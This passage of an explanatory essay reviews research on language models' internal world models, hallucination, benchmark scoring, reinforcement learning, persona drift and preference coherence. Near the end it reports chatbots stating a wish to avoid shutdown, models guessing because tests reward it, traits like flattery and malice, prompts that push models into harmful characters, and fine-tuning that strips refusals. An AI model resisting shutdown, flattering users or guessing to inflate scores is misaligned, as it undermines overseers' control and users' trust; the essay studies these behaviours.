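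They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then fine-tuned it to output the force on each planet in our own solar system, using the true force at 1% of the points. Newton's law is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The model's forces at the other points were poor. In a larger version with thousands of solar systems, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of the model's predictions, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't even include the distance. A simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities led to the right law every time.

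This is an example of what they call an inductive bias probe, which tests how a model generalizes from a little new data. On the street of four junctions, it would work like this:

1. Label each junction 0 or 1 at random, and give each route the label of the junction where it ends.
2. Fine-tune the model on a few labelled routes, then ask it to label others.
3. Repeat with many random labellings.
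4. Check how often the model gives two routes the same label when they end at the same junction, and how often it gives them different labels when they don't.

A model that generalizes by junction should do well on both measures. On a street with five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 on the first and 0.68 on the second, where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. On Othello openings it scored 0.70 and 0.62, no better than a transformer that learned the same labels from scratch. The boards it confused tended to have the same legal moves, like junctions B and C.

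These results are good evidence against the idea that accurate prediction by itself gives a model knowledge it can apply to any related task. They are weaker evidence about what the model contains, because fine-tuning tests whether the model can learn to use a representation with a small amount of new training. A model might encode the board in a form it can't learn to use from only 100 examples. In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the Othello transformer to report which player had more discs. It was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an untrained one, so pretraining had taught it something useful about the board.

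Another difficulty with the force experiment is that a planet's own mass, m₂, hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier star, so the positions reveal almost nothing about it. The simple method was given m₂. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two true forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion carries information about both masses, and still got a poor match and a wrong formula. The lack of information about m₂ is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

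The five formulas show that the model's force predictions don't follow Newton's law, but they don't show that the model switches between five laws. One fine-tuned model made all the predictions, and a formula search can return different short formulas when it fits different samples of the same complicated function.

### Kepler's model and Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the failure to how the orbit data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token. Every token starts with a random vector, so the model has to learn that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had learned this order only roughly. A linear probe of the token vectors explained 86% of the variation in position, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Gravity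 depends on distance, which is hard to compute when positions are represented this imprecisely.

They therefore trained new models on coordinates written as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors quickly sent the predicted planets into the sun or off to infinity. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training largely fixed this, because the models learned to continue from positions that were slightly wrong.

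What the models encoded then depended on how many earlier positions they could use. With 100, a linear probe recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call the 100-position model Keplerian and the two-position model Newtonian.

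The Newtonian result may owe a lot to the set-up. Over a short time step,

acceleration × (time step)² ≈ next position − 2 × current position + previous position

so a model that has two positions and predicts the next one correctly already has nearly everything needed to compute the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass. The probes show that the force is easy to read from the activations, but not that the model would apply Newton's law to a new problem. Liu and colleagues don't report repeating the fine-tuning test, and they used a simpler version of the data with a single time step.

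Their result shows that a model can lack the deeper explanation of orbits without having a fragmented picture of them. An ellipse is a correct and coherent description of a planet's path, and the model that used it predicted long orbits better than the Newtonian one. A model predicting positions doesn't need to represent forces if the shape of the orbit works as well.

### Inside the taxi model

Vafa and colleagues had inferred the taxi model's map from the driving directions it produced. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked for the map in the activations of the same random-walk model. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average to get a direction in activation space. They then located the taxi by finding the direction that best matched the model's current activations. For 99.6% of intersections,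 this method was right on at least 90% of visits.

They then edited the model's codes for the taxi's position. For a taxi one move from its destination, they removed the direction for its intersection and added the direction for another intersection, also one move from the destination but by a different turn. The model chose the correct turn for the new intersection in 93% of 200 cases. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8% of cases when they used the directions of random intersections. The model therefore uses these codes to choose turns.

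A list of intersections is not yet a map, which also has to record where each street leads. Beckmann and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- In the steering test, they added the direction for one intersection to the activations, gave the model a move such as north, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. They averaged the rest of the prompt so that no particular route could supply the answer. The correct next intersection came first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets, and was in the top five for 93.3%.
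- In the probing test, they trained a linear probe for each move to predict the next intersection from the model's activations during ordinary rides. It was right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of its training. With shuffled answers, it was right 0.03% of the time.

The two tests sometimes give conflicting results. As the researchers trained a smaller model, its top-five steering score fell from 59% to 32% while its probing score rose from 72% to 83%. They now trust the probing test more, and suggest that the steering test's artificial prompt leaves out earlier positions that the model normally uses. Their explanation is plausible, but a probe alone can't show that the model relies on the information the probe finds.

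The model also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a circular code for the direction of the destination. When they set it to a chosen bearing, the taxi went that way, with a median error of 18 degrees. The model's ability to head for a destination is separate from its ability to follow the streets. When they removed the compass, more than 99% of turns were still legal, but the taxi reached distant destinations only 23% of the time instead of 94%.

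### How overlapping codes cause wrong turns

If the random-walk model has a good map, why did its directions look so bad? Beckmann and colleagues' explanation starts with a shortage of space. The model needs codes for more than 4,500 intersections, but its activation vectors have only 1,600 numbers, and most of the variation among the codes lies in 244 dimensions. The codes therefore overlap, which researchers call superposition. The angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour's averages 48 degrees, where 90 would mean no overlap.

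At that angle, writing the correct intersection with strength 500 also gives its neighbour a reading of about 334, which leaves a margin of 166. If the strength falls to 250, the margin falls to 83. Noise from other codes can then give the wrong intersection the higher reading, and the model may choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but not where the taxi is.

Many such slips do no harm. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar codes, so the ones the model most easily confuses often allow the same turns. The model can then recover by looking back at its recent positions. This offers a new interpretation of the grouping by legal moves that Vafa and colleagues found in Othello, because in the taxi model that grouping exists alongside a detailed map and protects it from small errors.

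The model makes serious errors mainly on rides unlike those in its training data. Vafa and colleagues drew their map from trips with a median distance of 32 moves, compared with 9 in the training data. Beckmann and colleagues call these trips the stress test, and 8.5% of them included an illegal turn. More than half of those turns came when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1% of the training data met both conditions, and under them the model's encoding of the taxi's current position became much weaker.

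The researchers sorted the wrong turns by cause and then cleared the noise from the position code while keeping the signal for the true intersection:

| What went wrong in the stress test | Share of illegal turns | Fall in the probability of an illegal turn after clearing the noise |
|---|---|---|
| A similar intersection had the strongest code | 25% | 80% |
| The true intersection had the strongest code, but others still influenced the turn | 24% | 90% |
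| The code was so weak that an unrelated intersection took over | 29% | 63% |
| A signal for giving up was active, along with a lot of noise | 16% | 74% |

Strengthening the code for the true intersection also helped, and it helped more with the unrelated-intersection errors, which fell by 75%. Random edits of the same size had much less effect.

In the detour test, which forced the taxi's turn three times in four, 25.6% of rides included an illegal turn. A single forced turn didn't disturb the model's position code any more than a turn the model chose itself. But repeated forced turns drove the taxi away from its destination, and the same errors appeared when it was still far away late in the ride.

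The control with random slips couldn't have detected this, because a driver who has a perfect map but loses track of where she is will make systematic mistakes. A map drawn from her directions could look very strange.

### Why the compression score fell

The compression test is supposed to show whether a model treats two routes to the same intersection as ending in the same place. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of such routes. In every pair, the model's activations indicated the correct intersection at the end of both routes, yet 94 pairs failed the test.

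The failures came later, in the continuations. The test samples 30 continuations after one route, and the pair passes only if the model, given the other route, assigns every step of all 30 a probability above 1%. If the continuations average 50 moves, each pair requires 1,500 correct steps. By LeCun's formula, a model that fails on one step in 2,000 would pass only 47% of pairs.

To test this explanation, the researchers varied the destination while keeping the routes the same. The score fell from 0.98 for destinations up to four moves away to 0.17 for destinations more than 60 moves away. Illegal moves rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand, but the activations still identified the right intersection at the end of both routes in 99.8% of cases. A high score can also mislead. Early in training, a smaller model scored 0.40 because it made the same mistakes after both routes, even though fewer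 than 2% of its stress-test rides stayed on the map.

So incoherent behaviour doesn't prove that a model has an incoherent map. The same study also shows that an accurate map doesn't guarantee reliable behaviour, and a taxi passenger isn't helped by a model's accurate internal map if its directions are impossible to follow. Vafa and colleagues defined recovering the map in terms of which continuations a model accepts, and their conclusion about the random-walk model still holds under that definition.

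Better tracking didn't remove all the errors either. When Beckmann and colleagues added the code for the true intersection after every move, the share of stress-test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Detour success rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression from 0.52 to 0.69. The researchers also had to know where the taxi was to make these edits, so the edits help diagnose the fault but wouldn't fix a model whose true state nobody knows.

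Language agents provide another example in which much worse prediction led to only slightly worse performance. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, trained a model with seven billion weights to predict what it would see after each action in a text game about household tasks. For one version, they used real observations from the wrong moments as the targets. That version predicted correctly 27% of the time, compared with 57% for the version with the right targets. But it completed 34.6% of tasks on a single attempt, close to the other version's 37.3% and far above the original model's 11.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than accurate prediction. For example, both versions got stuck in loops less often than the original model.

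### The shortest-route models

The good map is in models trained on random walks. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measures to the other two taxi models:

| Training routes | Intersections identified on at least 90% of visits | Streets recovered by probing | Success under detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
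| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

The original suspicion seems right for the first two models. Vafa and colleagues' probes found the intersection from the models' activations more than 90% of the time, so the activations contain information about position, but not in a form that works well as a map. In one experiment on the shortest-route model, a probe was 92% accurate, but editing the position along its directions produced the right turn in only 20.5% of cases.

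The shortest-route model is the best example so far of the fault that the stability claim describes. It gives nearly perfect directions on ordinary trips but fails when there are detours. It also matters which kind of training data ordinary text resembles. People write with a purpose, much as taxi drivers usually drive to a destination, and they rarely explore every possibility as a random walk does. But text can also describe the map directly.

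### Facts that follow from other facts

A coherent model should also be able to work out facts it has never seen. If it has learned that going east from B leads to C, it should know that going west from C leads to B. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) built artificial worlds with 1,024 states and held back facts that followed from the others. Some of these facts depended on two moves being opposites, and others on two moves giving the same result in either order.

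They compared two ways of presenting the same paths. One named every state, as in "B, east, C, east, D". The other hid the middle states, as in "B, east, east, D". Small models trained with every state named learned the facts they were shown but did no better than chance on the ones they had to infer. Those trained with the middle states hidden averaged 96% on three kinds of rule. A likely reason is the shortcut from the path-star task, since a model given C only has to look up the next step from there.

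The researchers found a similar difference when they fine-tuned language models of up to four billion weights on facts about people with invented names. They used next-token prediction to train the models on sentences written either as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" or as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Models trained on the first form got about 1% of the inferred facts right, while those trained on the second got 73% of grandparents right and 45% of the cases where one relation was the exact opposite of another. The grandparent score overstates how well the models infer, because "parent's parent" nearly states the answer. When Detkov and Thomson removed such hints in an artificial world, a small transformer's score fell from 92% to 50%.

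Even with the middle states hidden, models still failed to infer a child from a parent when parents could have several children, and they did worse when one inferred fact depended on another. In one world, a model got 95% of single-step inferences right but only 49% of those that needed two steps. Training on longer paths raised the two-step figure to 95%.

These experiments suggest that incoherence can come from how the data present the world, not only from the training objective. The taxi rides resemble the second kind of training because they list turns without naming the intersections in between. That may be one reason the random-walk model built a map at all, though the shortest-route models were trained on data in the same format and mostly didn't build one.

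### Larger language models

Vafa and colleagues ran their 2024 test on eight language models, including GPT-4, using puzzles about three people in three seats. Two sets of clues that leave the same arrangements possible should permit the same further clues. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues, but it scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. No model reached 0.6 on either measure. Given the taxi reanalysis, a low compression score doesn't show that a model represents two equivalent situations differently. But these puzzles are short, so the difficulty of long continuations seen in the taxi model can't be assumed to explain the low scores here. Deciding between the two explanations would require examining the models' activations.

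In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave a small version of the force test, using five solar systems, to OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. They put 450 positions from a planet's orbit in the prompt, gave the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the others, without fine-tuning the models. Most of the answers were poor. Newton's law appears many times in the models' training data, and they can presumably state it, but the prompt called the forces only "outcomes", so the models first had to recognize that the law applied. The test therefore measured this recognition as much as any internal model of gravity.

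## After pretraining: truthfulness, aims and a stable character

Most of the theorems and experiments concern models trained only to predict the next token. The chatbots people use have also had post-training, which can change how often they state falsehoods, what they are rewarded for and which character they present.

### Why a good predictor states falsehoods

Log loss has no term for truth, so a model will tend to repeat the mistakes in its training text. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a good predictor will also invent plausible falsehoods, usually called hallucinations, even if everything in its training data is true.

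The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala's example is what and where a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. The proof doesn't apply to arithmetic, because arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn.

Birthdays are a simpler case. Suppose a training set contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday in the set.

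1. Turing and Good, whose work on smoothing undermined Chomsky's objection, showed that the share of items seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next item will be new. About 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would therefore give a birthday missing from the training set.
2. A model that matches its source will also devote about 20% of its birthday statements to birthdays it has never seen.
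3. For each of these people it has no clue to the date, and 364 of the 365 dates are wrong.
4. So nearly 20% of its birthday statements are false.

The errors occur on birthdays that are missing from the training data. The number of birthdays mentioned exactly once is used only to estimate how many are missing.

Kalai and Vempala's original bound subtracts a term that is too large for birthdays, because it needs falsehoods to outnumber facts by far more than 364 to one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a version that covers them, and that allows for questions and for training data containing "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

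error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question gets an answer only once, w is the number of wrong answers to each question, N is the number of examples and δ is the model's miscalibration. In the birthday example, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% minus the miscalibration.

A model is calibrated, in this sense, if the statements it rates as fairly probable are as common in its own output as in real text. Suppose those statements make up 70% of its output and 80% of real text. Scaling up their probabilities would lower the log loss, so training that can make such an adjustment should keep the gap, δ, small. This fits OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

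The theorem's most important assumption is that the training data contain no clues to the missing facts. Kalai and Vempala note that a model might hallucinate less about people who eat the same lunch every day, because it could learn their habits. Another assumption is that the training data contain no errors, but dropping it would probably increase hallucination.

A badly calibrated model could escape the bound, for example by answering every question with "I don't know" or only repeating statements from its training data. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a more useful model could also escape it through bad calibration. They proved, under similar assumptions, that a model that assigns probability to statements outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more data alone won't prevent this. But they assume that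 every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but wrong for sums. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that models can't make new, true statements.

### Errors that have other causes

Kalai and colleagues also connect writing to a simpler task, judging whether a statement is valid. Any language model can do this task if we count a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. They test this classifier on a mixture of half true statements and half random errors, and prove that, apart from small corrections,

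error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging

Anything that makes valid statements hard to recognize therefore also causes errors in the text a model generates. One cause is that some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. Another is that a model may fit an existing pattern poorly. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each time, perhaps partly because it receives the word as tokens such as "D" and "EEP" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

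Kalai and colleagues point out that their argument applies to any method of fitting a model to the distribution of text, not only to writing one token at a time. They also reject the conclusion that hallucination is inevitable, since a program with a database and a calculator could answer the questions those tools cover and say "I don't know" to the rest. Matching what people write conflicts with stating only what is true, which gives developers a reason to train a model further.

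The theory doesn't explain every well-known failure. Most academic papers appear in many lists and databases, so Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to invent references, although models notoriously did. They suggest limited capacity as one cause. The 2025 analysis attributes hallucination to both missing knowledge and bad incentives but doesn't separate them empirically. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment that tries to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer.

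### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because developers choose models by their scores on tests that reward guessing. These tests usually give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a random guess at a stranger's birthday has a higher expected score (1/365) than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other might give partial credit.

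Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 80% sure expects to gain 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 70% sure expects to lose 0.2.

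Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on 4,326 factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model's ordinary answers with its results under a simple safeguard: the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. When the questions didn't mention the scoring, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the scoring, the safeguard did better at every penalty they tried. With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. At penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had never answered.

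The experiment shows which scoring rules would favour a safeguard, but not that companies have turned safeguards down for this reason. There is better evidence that rewards can change the behaviour. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave models some reward for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

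Current models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) measures the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to get right. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest share, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It therefore gets about 22% of all questions wrong and leaves about 10% unanswered or partly answered, so wrong answers make up about 69% of the questions it fails to get right. Gemini 4 Argon is more cautious, but it probably got fewer than half of the questions right, since it isn't among the three models with the best net scores.

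So pretraining does create pressure towards falsehood, but that pressure doesn't determine how the finished system behaves. "Calibrated" can also mean that a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. A chatbot that abstains whenever it is unsure may be well calibrated in this sense, even though the rate at which it says "I don't know" no longer matches the rate at which people write it.

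### Raising the probability of what worked

Reinforcement learning changes what counts as success. McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, compares it with pretraining, which raises the probability of tokens in existing text. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answer, a program checks the outcome, and training makes the tokens of a successful answer more probable.

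Suppose a model tries a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25. A common method weights each answer by its reward minus the average. It raises the log probability of every token in the two right answers with a weight of 0.75, and lowers that of every token in the six wrong ones with a weight of 0.25. No existing text supplies the correct next token. A token becomes more probable because it was part of a right answer, even if nobody has written that answer before.

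McGoldrick draws an analogy with two chess programs. One predicts the move a grandmaster would probably make. The other is an ideal engine that has explored every possible game and picks the move with the best chance of winning. It would be odd to call the engine a next-move predictor, even though it also produces one move at a time. The contrast is less sharp in real language models, which begin reinforcement learning as predictors of human text and explore only a tiny fraction of what they could write.

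Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that "predictor" describes one level of a system and that critics apply it to another. He cites the theory of predictive coding, which holds that the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors. If the theory is right, people also learn by predicting their next input, but it doesn't follow that a person doing arithmetic is only guessing the next sensation. The theory is influential but disputed, and Alexander grants that the match with language models is close but not exact. His argument is a good answer to the claim that learning by prediction excludes thought, but, like his analogy with evolution, it isn't evidence about any particular model.

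Alexander reports that Piper's commenters see later training as only extra layers on a next-token predictor, which is true of the machinery. Lin writes that a system that calls tools and reads the results can act as a controller even though each call to the model is still a next-token prediction. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which gave a language model access to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

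"Prediction" normally implies that there is something for the prediction to match. After pretraining, a probability of 0.3 for a token is an estimate of how often people would write that token in that context. After reinforcement learning, the probability partly reflects what has earned rewards, and there may be no text against which to judge it right or wrong. Arguments that rely on the model producing one token after another still apply to the finished model, but arguments that rely on it matching human text, such as the theorem about calibration, apply only to the extent that it still does.

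### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If reinforcement learning only brings out what a pretrained model could already do, the commenters' picture of extra layers looks better. One common form of it gives their view some mathematical support. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, with a strength β. The distribution that best balances reward against penalty is

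new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the original model gives the right answer 1% of the time, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.2. The right answer's weight rises from 0.01 to 1.48, while the combined weight of the wrong answers stays at 0.99, so the new model is right 60% of the time. If the original model gave an answer zero probability, its probability would stay at zero.

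A model that samples its tokens gives almost every string some probability, including proofs that it wouldn't write even if it ran for the lifetime of the universe. So whether an ability was "already there" after pretraining has to depend on how many attempts it would take to see it, not just on whether the model could ever produce it.

Yang Yue and colleagues took this approach in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They let models try each problem k times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of that is

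1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but worse when k was large. For example, an original model might solve each of ten problems on 2% of attempts, while the trained model solves seven of them on 90% of attempts and never solves the other three. With one attempt per problem, the trained model would solve 63% of the problems on average and the original 2%. With 256 attempts, the trained model would solve 70% and the original about 99%. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training had made the models more efficient at finding solutions they could already find, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

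A model given many attempts can also guess the right answer by luck, especially in competitions where every answer is a whole number below 1,000. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an answer only if another model judged its reasoning to be correct, and reported that reinforcement learning then helped even with many attempts. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and found that it could solve some problems that the original had failed on every attempt.

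In December 2025, Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue tried to explain the conflict by using artificial reasoning tasks, which let them control what a model had seen in pretraining. Reinforcement learning produced new abilities when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were hard but within reach. Pretraining also had to include at least a little of the relevant material. The general question of whether reinforcement learning "adds" abilities or "selects" existing ones therefore looks badly posed, since the answer depends on the model and the problems. Because the models were small and the tasks artificial, the study leaves open how much long training can improve a large model.

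Neither answer helps the critics much. If reinforcement learning mostly selects among abilities the model already has, then next-token prediction produced the abilities that critics thought it couldn't. If reinforcement learning adds new abilities, then a description of pretraining is a poor guide to what the finished model can do.

### One character or many?

A pretrained model can continue text written by an ornithologist or a conspiracy theorist. Post-training gives a chatbot a default character, usually a helpful assistant, and people naturally take it for a single speaker with beliefs. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds instead describe the model as playing a part, and say that the text so far determines which parts remain possible.

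Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions and then gives up. The chatbot names an object that fits its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. A person playing honestly would have had one object in mind throughout. They argue that the chatbot never chose an object, and that the conversation only narrowed the range of players it could be simulating.

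This evidence is about how particular chatbots play, and it doesn't show that a language model can't commit to something in advance. Claude sometimes plans a rhyme before it writes the line. A model that reasons in writing before it replies could record its object there.

On the role-play account, a chatbot that says it wants to avoid being shut down may be playing the kind of AI that appears in its training text. Shanahan and colleagues still warn that if such a system can send emails or spend money, it may do as much harm as one that means what it says.

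Lin also denies that language models have unified beliefs or intentions, and thinks that chat interfaces and post-training encourage the impression that they do. One of Lin's examples is DeepSeek-R1, whose official version refuses some political questions, partly because of filters and partly because of its weights. Since the weights are public, other groups have fine-tuned or edited them to remove many of the refusals, and report that the model kept most of its abilities. The same starting weights can therefore produce models that express conflicting values.

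### Measuring a change of character

Researchers have begun to locate character traits in models' activations. For *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues prompted two small open models both to show and to avoid a trait such as flattery, malice or making things up. They computed the trait's persona vector as the difference between a model's average activations in the two cases, much as Karvonen had computed a skill vector for chess.

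Adding a trait's vector to a model's activations made the model show that trait. The further fine-tuning moved a model along one of these vectors, the more the model showed the corresponding trait, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97. Some of the training data that caused such shifts had no obvious connection to character, such as wrong answers to maths problems. A developer could therefore change a model's character without intending to.

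In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Christina Lu and colleagues looked for the default character in the activations of three open models with 27 to 70 billion weights. They had the models play 275 characters and recorded the average activations for each. The activations varied most along a direction that had roles close to the usual assistant, such as consultant and evaluator, at one end and roles far from it, such as ghost and hermit, at the other. A similar direction already existed in pretrained versions of the models, so post-training seems to build the assistant partly from characters the models learned from text.

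The researchers then tracked the models' positions along this axis through long simulated conversations. The models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions of what AI systems are. The content of the user's latest message predicted more than half of the variation in position, so the drift didn't come only from models compounding their own mistakes. Models far from the assistant end were more likely to take on other identities and to give harmful replies. When the researchers kept the activations within their normal range along the axis, harmful replies to prompts designed to change the model's character fell by roughly half, with little effect on its abilities.

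These measurements support the stability claim as it applies to character. Post-training gives a model a default character, but an ordinary conversation can move the model away from it. But a change of character needn't disturb what the model represents about the world. For example, Karvonen's chess model could play like a stronger or weaker player while almost all its moves remained legal.

### Are a model's preferences coherent?

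A model whose character shifts might still choose consistently. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving an animal. They gave each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², and looked for the values that best predicted the choices:

P(model prefers x to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

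Φ converts the scaled difference into a probability. If x is worth one unit more than y and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. A model that preferred x to y, y to z and z to x would fit badly, because no set of values is consistent with all three preferences.

More capable models fitted better and had fewer such cycles, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models improve. Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that it valued lives in some countries more than in others.

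Other researchers found that models' answers depend heavily on how questions are asked. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Paul Röttger and colleagues showed that models answered a political questionnaire differently when they could reply freely than when they had to pick an option. The answers also changed with the wording used to force a choice. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested surveys of models' cultural values. They found that preferences were unstable across formats, and that a model's apparent agreement with a culture on some questions poorly predicted its agreement on others.

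The two sets of results can both be right, because they describe different things. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picks the option labelled A counts as indifferent between the two outcomes. This is a sensible way to remove position bias, but the coherence they found is then a property of an average over prompts, and a different set of prompts might produce a different average. Forced choices also prevent a model from answering that it has no preference. A strong claim about what a model values would require the same ranking to hold across formats, in free replies and in decisions with consequences.

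### Reports of a model's interests

Some researchers ask whether AI systems might have interests that matter morally, and a chatbot's own statements are an obvious place to look. Suppose one says that it would rather not be switched off. The statement is evidence of an interest only if the chatbot would be less likely to make it without the interest:

strength of the evidence = P(statement | interest) / P(statement | no interest)

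If training on human text and a leading question would produce the statement 90% of the time whether or not the chatbot had the interest it claims, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the statement is no evidence that it does. If the chatbot expresses a preference for an option listed first and the opposite preference when the same option is listed last, the order explains its answer better than any interest does.

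Unstable answers do not prove that a model has no interests, since people's stated preferences also change with the wording of a question. If the role-play account is right, it is also unclear whose interests a report describes. The assistant, the underlying model and a character the assistant drifts into after an hour of intimate conversation may have no interests in common.

Perfectly stable answers wouldn't be enough either. Developers can train a model to say that it has feelings, or that it has none, in every format and language, and its consistency would then reflect the training. Ethan Perez and Robert Long (2023) proposed training models to answer questions about themselves that researchers can check, such as how they would behave in a given situation, then testing whether that accuracy carries over to new questions. If a model passed, its other reports would have some credibility,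 though nobody can yet check the reports that matter most. Until then, a stated preference deserves more weight if it stays the same when the question is reworded or the model plays a different character, if the model acts on it even when that means giving something up, and if its developers didn't train it to state that preference.
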